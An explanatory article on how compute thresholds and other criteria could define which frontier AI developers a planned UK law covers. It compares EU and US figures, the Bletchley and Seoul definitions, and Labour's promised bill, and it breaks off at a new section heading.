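# Compute criteria in the United Kingdom's planned frontier AI legislation

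## What a compute threshold is and how a British law comes about

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty applies to the model or its developer. The European Union has one in force, and the United States had one at federal level from 2023 to 2025. The United Kingdom has neither a compute threshold nor a general AI statute. British governments have said since 2023 that developers of the most powerful models, which they call frontier AI, may need binding rules. In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government promised legislation on those developers, but it has not introduced a frontier AI bill. Anyone drafting such a bill has to decide early whom it covers, because few companies train these models and many build products on them.

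### Training compute and how to estimate it

"Compute" can mean either the hardware that runs AI systems or the amount of arithmetic that the hardware performs. A compute threshold concerns the arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Large training runs now take 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) FLOP or more. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed.

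There is less agreement on which computing to count than on the unit. A developer first pre-trains a model on a very large amount of data, which takes most of the computing, and then fine-tunes it on smaller and more specialised data. Answering users after release also takes computing, called "inference", but this is not training compute. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for the count, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

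EU law uses a broader measure, which adds up all the computing that raises a model's capabilities before release. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, the computing behind all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments that informed the staff but did not directly contribute to the model's capabilities, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour a smaller model learns to copy. A developer can therefore produce a small and rather capable model without counting the parent's training.

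The guidelines also give a formula for an estimate from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100), and utilisation is 35%.

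- Together the chips have a peak speed of 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second.
- At 35% utilisation they achieve 0.35 × 10^20 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
- Ninety days are 90 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 7,776,000 seconds.
- The run therefore takes 3.5 × 10^19 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The estimate of 2.7 × 10^26 is 27 times the European threshold of 10^25 and 2.7 times the former American threshold of 10^26. The same cluster would pass 10^25 after a little over three days and 10^26 after about 33 days. Utilisation is the least certain of the four inputs. At 50%, which the Commission assumes in its own examples, the estimate is 3.9 × 10^26. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, here about 1.9 to 3.5 × 10^26, and every value in that range is above both thresholds. For a run estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, the same margin would extend below the European threshold.

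A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For a dense transformer, the common type of language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would take about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 45 trillion tokens to match the compute of the 90-day run above.

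### What a regulator can measure, and when

A law can pick out frontier developers by the training compute of their models, by what the models can do, or by features of the company. Drafters often combine these criteria.

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know either the number of chips, the length of the training run and the chips' utilisation, or the size of the model and its training data. Developers work these out when they plan a run and reserve the hardware, so the regulator can have an estimate before training starts. It can check the estimate afterwards, for instance against the chip-hours a cloud company billed to the developer.

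A capability criterion requires the regulator to measure how well a model performs particular tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Evaluators do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a score, or by red-teaming, in which they try by hand to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Both methods need a model that is at least partly trained, so before training the regulator has only forecasts. Results can also go out of date, since fine-tuning or access to new tools may add abilities after the test. Pistillo and colleagues add that small changes in the wording of a question can shift scores, and that showing a model lacks an ability is far harder than showing it has one.

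To apply a company-based criterion, the regulator checks the developer's accounts for its revenue or research spending, which large companies already report every year. It can do this before a particular model exists. It is hard to decide what to count, however, because a conglomerate may have enormous revenue but a tiny AI laboratory, while a new company may spend heavily on training with almost no revenue.

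California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how drafters mix these tests. As the state legislature passed it in 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if that computing cost more than $100 million. The cost condition concerns the training run, but it works a little like a company-based criterion because only a well-funded developer can meet it. The governor vetoed the bill. Pistillo and colleagues support compute thresholds in general as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger in themselves.

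### The European and American figures

The figures 10^25 and 10^26 come up repeatedly in British discussion of thresholds. They come from legal instruments that work differently, and only the European one is still in force.

The EU's AI Act has a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce the large-scale dangers their models pose. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is used as evidence of these capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text of the Act as at 27 July 2026, a model "shall be presumed" to have them when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. That text includes the summer 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which did not change the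 figure.

The presumption is rebuttable, so the developer may try to disprove it. A developer estimates its compute before the main training run begins, and if the estimate is above the threshold, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. In the example above, it would report 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP and explain its method. It may also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for instance because its benchmark results are well behind those of the leading models. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the case. According to the Commission, safeguards that the developer has built or plans to build are not valid grounds for rebuttal, because the risk they address still exists.

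The threshold can also miss capable models, so the Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can change the figure through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under authority from the main law. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The guidelines gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

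The American figure triggered a duty to report. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these by capability, and they were, broadly, models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to tell the government about planned and current training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights (the parameters that make up the model), and the results of red-teaming.

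Since nobody had yet turned that definition into technical conditions, Biden set interim ones. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if their peak speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second, which is the speed of the 100,000 chips in the worked example. The reporting section had no procedure like the European one for arguing that a model was harmless. However, companies above a threshold only had to report, and did not need permission to train or release a model.

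President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, so 10^26 is no longer the American federal standard. His administration has since chosen a capability criterion. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The new order contains no compute figure. Developers take part voluntarily, and may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The section that sets out these arrangements may not be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

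### From white paper to Act of Parliament

British ministers usually announce a policy well before they legislate for it, and the documents they publish along the way carry different weight. A white paper sets out the policy the government intends to follow, but it is not legally binding. The Conservative government published one on AI in March 2023. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, the plan was for existing regulators to apply a common set of principles in their own fields, without a new general law. A white paper often comes with a consultation, a period in which companies, charities and the public can comment, after which the government publishes a response. The government published its response to the AI consultation on 6 February 2024.

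Each session of Parliament normally lasts about a year and opens with the King's Speech, which ministers write and the King reads out. The speech lists the bills the government plans, but these plans have no legal force. The government can drop them or introduce other bills. In the speech of 17 July 2024, the new government spoke of placing requirements on developers of "the most powerful" AI models.

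Formal law-making starts with a bill. A government bill is one that a minister introduces. In the House where it starts, it has a formal first reading, a debate on its principles at second reading, line-by-line examination in committee, a report stage for further changes, and a final debate at third reading. It then goes through the same stages in the other House. The Commons and the Lords must ordinarily agree on one text before the bill receives Royal Assent and becomes an Act. A government with a majority in the Commons can expect to pass most of its bills, so the prospects for frontier AI legislation depend largely on whether ministers introduce a bill.

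Other members of either House can introduce a private member's bill. It goes through the same stages but gets little parliamentary time, and it rarely becomes law without the government's support. Bills that have not finished by the end of a session normally fall, although the Commons can agree to carry over a government bill. The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, for example, failed to become law under the previous government, and a member of the House of Lords introduced it again on 4 March 2025. White & Case note that it would have the government create a new regulator, the AI Authority. Members mostly use private members' bills to put an idea on the record and make a minister reply to it.

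An amendment is a change to the text of a bill that is already before Parliament. Ministers, opposition members and backbenchers can all propose one, and it may add a whole new clause if the clause falls within the subject of the bill. AI rules can therefore become law without an AI bill. The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was added this way in autumn 2026.

Secondary legislation is the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act. Parliament can approve or reject these rules but, except in rare cases, cannot amend them. Some need a vote in favour from both Houses, while others take effect unless either House objects. If a compute threshold stands only in an Act, changing it takes another Act. Drafters can avoid this by putting the figure in regulations, or by putting it in the Act and giving ministers a power to update it. The European Commission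 can likewise amend the EU's 10^25 line, and Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to replace his interim figures and keep the new ones up to date. A British bill could therefore make compute part of the test without containing any number, and readers would have to wait for the regulations to learn which models it covered.

A capability criterion would need someone to test the models. Britain already has a public body with that experience, the AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and relies on voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. Ministers set it up without an Act of Parliament, so it began without statutory footing (an existence and powers fixed by law). Whether it should have legal powers has been part of the debate over a frontier AI bill from early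 on.

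## How the Bletchley summit and the 2024 government response defined frontier AI

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government settled on an official definition of frontier AI when it planned the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It needed the definition to decide which AI systems the delegates would discuss, and had no reason yet to decide who should have legal duties. Three months after the summit, ministers used nearly the same words to argue for binding rules on developers, and in May 2024 sixteen companies accepted this wording in a set of voluntary commitments.

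### The wording at Bletchley

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models". Such a model "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and its abilities "match or exceed" those of "today's most advanced models". Officials built on definitions that companies and civil society groups already used, and they included no figure for training compute or anything else.

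"General-purpose" separates these models from narrow AI, which performs one task or a small set of them. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, counted large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as frontier AI. It excluded AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) and the image generator DALL·E 3 because their range of tasks was too small, however well they performed them. Officials did not tie the term to one design, and noted that future frontier systems might not be based on language models.

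"A wide variety of tasks" adds little to "general-purpose". The definition does not say how many tasks a model must perform or how well, so a model that can hold a conversation, translate, summarise a report and write some code would seem to satisfy both phrases. The definition does not explain "highly capable" either. Whether a model counts as frontier AI therefore depends mostly on the phrase "match or exceed".

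This last phrase sets a relative test. An evaluator cannot apply it by examining one model alone, because the answer depends on how good the other models are. It is also unclear how to make the comparison. A model might equal the leader on average but trail it at mathematics, or trail it nearly everywhere and beat it at writing malicious code. Officials did not say which of these would count as a match, or how close a model had to come. They did intend to leave some general-purpose models out. A diagram of the summit's scope in the discussion paper puts "sub-frontier foundation models" outside it, together with low-risk narrow systems. (Foundation models are models that developers train on very broad data and that others can adapt to many uses.)

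The British government defined frontier AI by rank among models, although it justified its interest in the frontier by the risks there, chiefly misuse in biological or cyber attacks and loss of human control over advanced systems. A 2023 paper by a group of researchers, a few of them from OpenAI, put risk in the definition. Nerlich (2023), who traced the history of the phrase on a University of Nottingham blog, quotes its description of frontier models as foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Under that definition, a model's classification depends on whether it might be dangerous enough, and the release of a better model does not change it.

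The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signed by 28 countries and the European Union, adopted a somewhat wider version. It covers models that "could perform" many tasks, where the introduction has "can perform", and adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A model that only designs proteins might therefore count as frontier AI. It is unclear whether the "match or exceed" phrase, which follows this addition, also applies to narrow models. If it does, someone has to decide which models a protein-design model should match.

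The declaration is not legally binding. Its signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They also accepted that countries might classify risks differently depending on their national circumstances and legal frameworks. Britain therefore remained free to use a different definition in its own law.

### What follows from a moving standard

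The word "today's" could refer to the day of publication or to the day someone compares a model with the best ones available. On the first reading, the standard was fixed in autumn 2023, and every later model as good as the best models of that time is frontier AI. Officials evidently meant the second, since they described continuing work to identify "where the frontier of AI development currently is" and where it might go next.

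On this reading, the definition never needs updating. The best general-purpose model always qualifies because it matches itself, and the group around it stays small unless several developers are nearly level. This suits a government that wants to deal with a few companies. But an unchanged model can drop out of the group because a competitor released something better, and a large advance by one company could remove all its rivals at once.

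A model does not become less dangerous when more capable models overtake it. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a UK government paper from October 2023 that was not a statement of policy, forecast that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would almost certainly keep improving while remaining behind the frontier. If one of them reached, two years later, the abilities that had worried the delegates at Bletchley, but the leading companies had built more capable models by then, it would still be outside the definition, although its developer could no longer control who used it.

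### The February 2024 case for binding rules

The government kept the summit's moving standard when it turned to regulation. Its consultation on the March 2023 white paper drew 359 usable written submissions. Michelle Donelan, the Science Secretary, presented the government's response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), to Parliament on 6 February 2024.

For most AI, ministers still thought it better to regulate particular uses than the technology. They made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose AI", meaning foundation models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. This was the summit's definition of frontier AI under a new name. The glossary gives that definition under "frontier AI", then explains that the response focuses on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. Ministers added that such models would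 generally range from novice to expert ability, and that some would outperform any human at some tasks. They discussed narrow models separately and left them out of the proposed duties for the time being, because they thought an existing regulator was more likely to cover them.

The glossary defines developers as organisations that "invest large amounts of resource" in designing, building and pre-training the most capable foundation models. This is close to a company-based criterion, though it specifies no amount of money. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model would not meet the definition, and the government stressed that it was targeting a small number of companies.

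The argument for treating these models differently starts from the fact that one model can serve many industries. If hospitals and recruitment firms both use a model that produces biased results, the same flaw does harm in both places. No single regulator is responsible for the model, and many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against its developer. The law more often applies to the company that uses the system, which may know little about how it works.

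The response illustrates this with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a fictional British supplier. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. The bias came from a foundation model that a foreign company had trained on skewed employment records. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, and is difficult to apply to companies further up the supply chain. The firm could not easily have found the fault and could not have repaired it. Ministers concluded that new duties on the developers of such models might better address the risks.

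The government was not ready to legislate. Seven leading companies had published their safety policies before the summit at Donelan's request, and companies had agreed to voluntary testing of new models. The government thought these voluntary measures were enough for the moment but expected them to weaken, because companies were competing hard to release better models, their commercial interests might differ from the public's, and voluntary arrangements would be harder to run if many more firms reached the frontier. It said that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured".

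The 2024 response set several conditions for introducing binding rules. Existing safeguards and legal powers would have to be inadequate, and ministers would have to doubt that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises. Ministers would also need to have identified targeted measures and be confident that these would reduce risk considerably without unduly holding back innovation and competition. These conditions were demanding, since the government admitted in the same document that it did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do. Labour promised binding rules a few months later, in its manifesto for the July election.

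The possible duties ranged from openness about training data to risk management and corporate governance rules. The government was also exploring permits and licences, which some respondents had suggested. Scope matters more under licensing than it did at Bletchley, because a developer that wrongly believed itself exempt could be training or selling a model unlawfully.

### Compute and benchmarks as proxies

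In its 2024 response, the government went beyond the summit definition and considered how to identify frontier models in practice. It proposed "dynamic thresholds that can quickly respond to advances in AI development". The first thresholds could be based on forecasts of capability, which would use two measurable proxies, training compute and capability benchmarking. The government described benchmarking as assessing abilities in particular areas of risk to find where high capability means high risk. It did not specify a number of FLOP or name a benchmark.

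The consultation on the 2023 white paper had already asked whether respondents agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool for governing foundation models. *The UK approach to generative AI*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes a proposal in the white paper for regulators to review any model trained on more than a certain quantity of data.

Respondents were almost evenly divided on using compute as a proxy. In the main text, the UK government reported that half thought it inadequate, and that some of them would rather assess capabilities and applications. The annex adds that nearly half "somewhat agreed" it would be useful alongside other measures, for example to help decide which models should follow certain requirements. The UKRI TAS Hub, a publicly funded research group on autonomous systems, supported it in *AI Regulation Proposals*. Many of the doubters argued that technical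 change would soon make any compute threshold out of date. These are rough proportions of the people who chose to answer, and the government warned that the sample might not represent public opinion.

Ministers accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy and said they wanted to define scope by capabilities and the associated risks "wherever possible". They kept compute because some controls "might need to be in place before a model's capability is known", in which case "limited and careful use of proxies may be necessary". This reasoning is sound for some duties. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft during training, for example, has to begin before anyone can test the finished model, and a developer can estimate compute at that stage.

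The government also claimed that compute and benchmarks together could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for now. It cited only its preliminary analysis and gave no data alongside the claim. Its discussion paper for the summit contains some of the relevant evidence, both for and against the claim.

Scaling laws support the use of compute as a criterion. Researchers have found that a model's skill at predicting the next word of a text improves in a regular way with the compute and data used in training, and this relationship held over many orders of magnitude. Skill at prediction is closely related to performance on many other tasks, and scores on broad test collections rise with training compute. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute can therefore make a fair guess at its general level of capability.

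Particular abilities are much harder to forecast. The UK government wrote in the discussion paper that nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a model would gain from more compute. Some capabilities had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale, though researchers disputed this interpretation. Users had often discovered abilities that the developers had missed. Better fine-tuning data, better prompts and access to tools such as web browsers could also improve a finished model for very little extra compute. Regulators worry mostly about particular abilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, and compute predicts these least well. Benchmarks in specific areas of risk would help, but the government did not explain how they could inform a forecast before training. Presumably evaluators would test an earlier or smaller model and extrapolate.

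The word "dynamic" creates a further difficulty. According to the discussion paper, spending on compute for frontier models had been tripling every year, while the price of a unit of compute fell by about 30%. Better algorithms had also halved each year the compute needed for a given result. Suppose that leading models took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, that a minister set the threshold there, and that these trends continued for two years.

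- The compute of leading runs grows by 3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 4.3 times a year, or about 18 times in two years, to roughly 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.
- The compute needed to equal the leaders of 2023 halves twice, to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Because of advances in AI development, a law meant to cover only the leading developers would now need a threshold 18 times higher, while a law meant to still cover every model as capable as those of 2023 would need one a quarter as high. The government wants to target the small number of developers of the most powerful systems, which suggests raising the threshold, but it also wants to base scope on capabilities and their risks, which suggests lowering it. In its response, the government does not choose between the two changes, although it says there might need to be "a range of thresholds".

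The Bletchley declaration's definition of frontier AI included some narrow models, but a compute threshold high enough for leading language models would miss a small model trained on biological data. Biden's executive order had dealt with this by setting a separate, much lower threshold for such models. The British government's response left the treatment of highly capable narrow systems open pending further evidence.

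### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the next international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments use the Bletchley definition of frontier AI with small changes. The definition covers "models or systems", refers to "the most advanced models" without the word "today's", and gives no compute figure.

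The Seoul commitments do contain thresholds, but these govern what a company does about a model the commitments already cover, whereas a compute threshold in law would determine which models are covered. Each company promised to set out the points at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to check whether its models had reached them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below those points.

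The companies chose these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They could define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people would use the model, or other relevant factors. Companies could therefore use compute as one factor, but they did not have to. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards.

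Most of the companies' published safety policies also define their thresholds by capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds capability thresholds in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies of xAI and Magic, which develops AI for writing software, depend more on benchmark scores than most of the others.

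The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but this proved difficult for outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve company policies published since Seoul, found many of the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The scores measure only the published policies, and a company may well be more careful in practice than its policy suggests. Still, a regulator would have trouble enforcing these policies as written.

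### The definition as a legal test

The summit definition worked at Bletchley and Seoul because nobody had to apply it to a disputed case. The Bletchley hosts used it to choose a subject for around 100 participants, and no company lost anything by being just inside or outside the boundary. In Seoul, companies came under the commitments by signing them, so they had little reason to argue afterwards that their models were not quite advanced enough to be covered.

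A statute would apply to developers who had not volunteered, and some of them would contest it. To decide whether it was covered, a developer would have to know how good its competitors' models were, perhaps including unreleased ones. Its position could also change during a training run that lasts for months. A company that set out to match the leader might find by the end that the leader had moved ahead, and be unsure whether duties had ever applied to the run. In any prosecution, the regulator would have to show which models were the most advanced on a given date, choose the tests for comparing them, and persuade a court that a gap of a few points was or was not a match.

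In February 2024, no body was responsible for making these comparisons either. The new AISI came closest, but the UK government stated that it was "not a regulator". Its evaluations would also not designate any system as safe, because it was unclear whether existing techniques could support such a finding.

Other lawmakers usually avoid the problem by adding a numerical threshold to the general definition or replacing the definition with one. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the American think tank Third Way, reports that laws most commonly define frontier models by training compute. The EU's AI Act has the same "match or exceed" standard as the summit, but it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations meets that standard, so a developer can check its own records instead of studying its rivals' models. Outside experts later proposed numerical thresholds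 for a British bill too.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is a useful test case for the definition because it was one step behind the leading model when the delegates met. OpenAI had released it only months before GPT-4. In the discussion paper's comparison of the two, GPT-3.5 scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median.

A new model with exactly the abilities of GPT-3.5, released during the week of the summit, would have been general-purpose and able to perform a wide variety of tasks. But it would not have matched GPT-4, so it would have been a sub-frontier foundation model and out of scope. If it had been released at the beginning of March 2023, before GPT-4 came out, there would have been a strong case that it was at the frontier. Under a statute with this wording, the company would have owed duties in the first week of March and been free of them by the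 end of the month, even though the model had not changed.

Even for November 2023 the result is open to argument. The government's own example of frontier AI was the models "underlying ChatGPT", and the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. A regulator could cite this to bring the new model into scope. The Australian Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* (2023) took the opposite view, that ChatGPT did not qualify as frontier AI whether it ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Its version of the definition combined the "match or exceed" test with a requirement for dangerous capabilities, which partly explains the difference. A court would have had at least three positions to choose from: that both models were covered, that only GPT-4 was, or that neither was.

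The two proxies in the 2024 response would have given a more predictable answer for the imagined model. Its developer would compare its training compute with a published figure, and evaluators would test the finished model in the chosen areas of risk. Low results on both would exempt it. A model with modest compute that its developer had fine-tuned to score very highly in one dangerous field would be harder to classify. If the law required a model to exceed both thresholds, it would not cover this one. If exceeding either were enough, the model would be covered, though perhaps only after training, when the test results came in. The response leaves the question of what "a compound threshold for intervention" would look like to later work.

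## Labour's promise of a bill for a handful of companies

Labour committed itself to binding rules before the Conservatives had responded to their own consultation. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak accepted that AI would probably need binding rules but said he would not "rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, accused him of inaction. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), a Labour government would force companies to report before training models above a certain capability threshold and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight.

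Kyle repeated the plan on BBC television in February 2024. Companies would have to tell the government when they planned to develop systems over a certain level of capability, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the proposal as a statutory code that would require companies to share information about their testing.

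A duty to report before training is awkward to base on a model's capabilities, because the developer can only forecast them at that stage. Training compute is the obvious substitute, and Biden had chosen it for his reporting duty three days before Kyle's statement. Kyle complained that the United States and the EU were leaving Sunak behind, but Labour gave no compute figure in either account of its plan.

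### The manifesto and the King's Speech of 2024

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour reduced the plan to half a sentence, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The other half promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The sentence is in the chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, just after a proposal for a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals.

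Labour described coverage by both company and model but gave no number for either, whether of FLOP, revenue or research spending. "Handful" indicates how many companies Labour expected to regulate, but a company cannot tell from the word whether it is one of them. A drafter could still use the word to check a proposed threshold, by counting the developers above it. If a compute threshold were fixed, that count would rise as training runs grew, and ministers would have to raise the threshold from time to time to keep to a handful. "Most powerful" is a relative standard, like the one at Bletchley, and could refer to a model's abilities or to the resources that went into it.

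The King read out the new government's programme on 17 July 2024. The sentence on AI in the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) commits ministers to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which would impose duties on "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". It again includes no numerical threshold.

This was weaker than the manifesto, in which Labour had promised to introduce regulation. Now it would seek to establish legislation. The new wording also dropped "handful" and "companies", so "those working to develop" the most powerful models could, read literally, include a university or a state laboratory. Ministers probably did not intend to widen the group, because on 21 November 2024 one of them told the House of Lords that the government was committed to binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most advanced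 AI models". The debate is in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

The published text of the speech gives the name of a bill in brackets after most promises of legislation, but not after the sentence on AI. The background notes from the Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), have a separate entry for each bill, including a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a Digital Information and Smart Data Bill. They have no entry for an AI bill, and Keir Starmer's introduction refers only to strengthening "safety frameworks". Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 new bills in the programme and noted that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific AI law.

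### Peter Kyle's narrow bill

Kyle became technology secretary after the election, and the first details of his bill came out in the press. The *Financial Times* reported that he had reassured technology companies about the bill, which would cover only the most advanced models. It would put the existing voluntary agreements between companies and government into law and turn AISI into a separate government body. The newspaper attributed this to people briefed on the discussions, according to TipRanks' *UK's AI bill will be narrowly focused on most advanced models*. The trade magazine Computing added that Kyle had told the companies it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which members of Parliament add provisions about other subjects.

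Kyle publicly confirmed the outline on 6 November 2024 at a *Financial Times* conference. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* quotes him as saying that the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code". The bill, he said, would still make such agreements with leading developers legally binding. AISI would become an arm's-length body (a public organisation that ministers do not run day to day) to give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

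Accounts of that day differ on when Kyle would present the bill. The *Financial Times* reported that he would do so in the current parliament, which could last until 2029. Tech Monitor wrote that he would do so in the current parliamentary session, which ran from July 2024 until spring 2026. He did not present a bill in that session.

Tech Monitor also wrote that the bill would focus on advanced frontier models that generate text, images and videos. This does not quite fit the Bletchley definition, since British officials had left the image generator DALL·E 3 out of frontier AI. But the wording is the reporter's and may loosely describe models that handle several kinds of content, so it is weak evidence that ministers had changed the definition.

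In December, Kyle told MPs that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary framework became law. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports that he also said any legislation would be broad, to avoid over-regulation. He presumably meant that the government would write the bill in general terms, because he had been promising companies that its subject would be narrow. Such a bill would probably leave technical figures to secondary legislation.

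A bill that turned existing agreements into law and bound only the signatories would need no test of coverage, but it would miss any developer that had refused to cooperate and any new company that never signed. Ministers could have named companies in regulations, which would match the promise of a handful literally, but they would then have had to notice each new developer and add it. A compute threshold would cover a new company as soon as it planned a large enough training run.

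Given the promise not to make testing stricter, a company that already gave AISI early access to its models would have lost little under Kyle's bill except the freedom to stop. The definition mattered most for developers outside the agreements, and ministers had not said how they would identify those developers.

### The consultation that ministers promised

In January 2025 the government came close to consulting the public on that question. In a report on AI governance, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had urged it to stand ready to introduce AI legislation. Parliament's website dates the government's reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025), to 10 January. The law firm Wiggin quotes the reply's commitment to consult shortly on "highly targeted" legislation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful systems.

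The consultation was to cover how the law would capture the most powerful models, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Labour ministers came no closer than this to discussing thresholds. They had left the choice of test open and would have had to put options to developers and researchers. Training compute was an obvious candidate. Ministers also accepted that many other AI issues needed regulatory oversight, but they left those to existing regulators rather than the proposed bill.

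Three days later the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations that Starmer had commissioned from the adviser Matt Clifford. Recommendation 23 was to keep supporting and expanding AISI. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers agreed and added that they would consult on legislation about the critical risks of "the next generation of the most powerful AI models", with a delivery date of spring 2025. They also wanted AISI to become a statutory body.

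The words "next generation" added another uncertainty, because the duties might have applied only to models that did not exist yet. Developers would then have needed a date or a technical criterion to separate the generations. Ministers now also argued that legislation would help growth by giving companies regulatory certainty. A company can have that certainty only if it knows whether the law covers it, which favours a test with a definite answer.

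Ministers discussed compute at length in the same document, but only as hardware that Britain needed. They agreed to expand the country's sovereign computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030. They did not connect this with the legislation or suggest measuring a developer's training runs. The government did not hold the consultation in spring 2025 and has not published a draft bill.

### How a wider bill changes the question of scope

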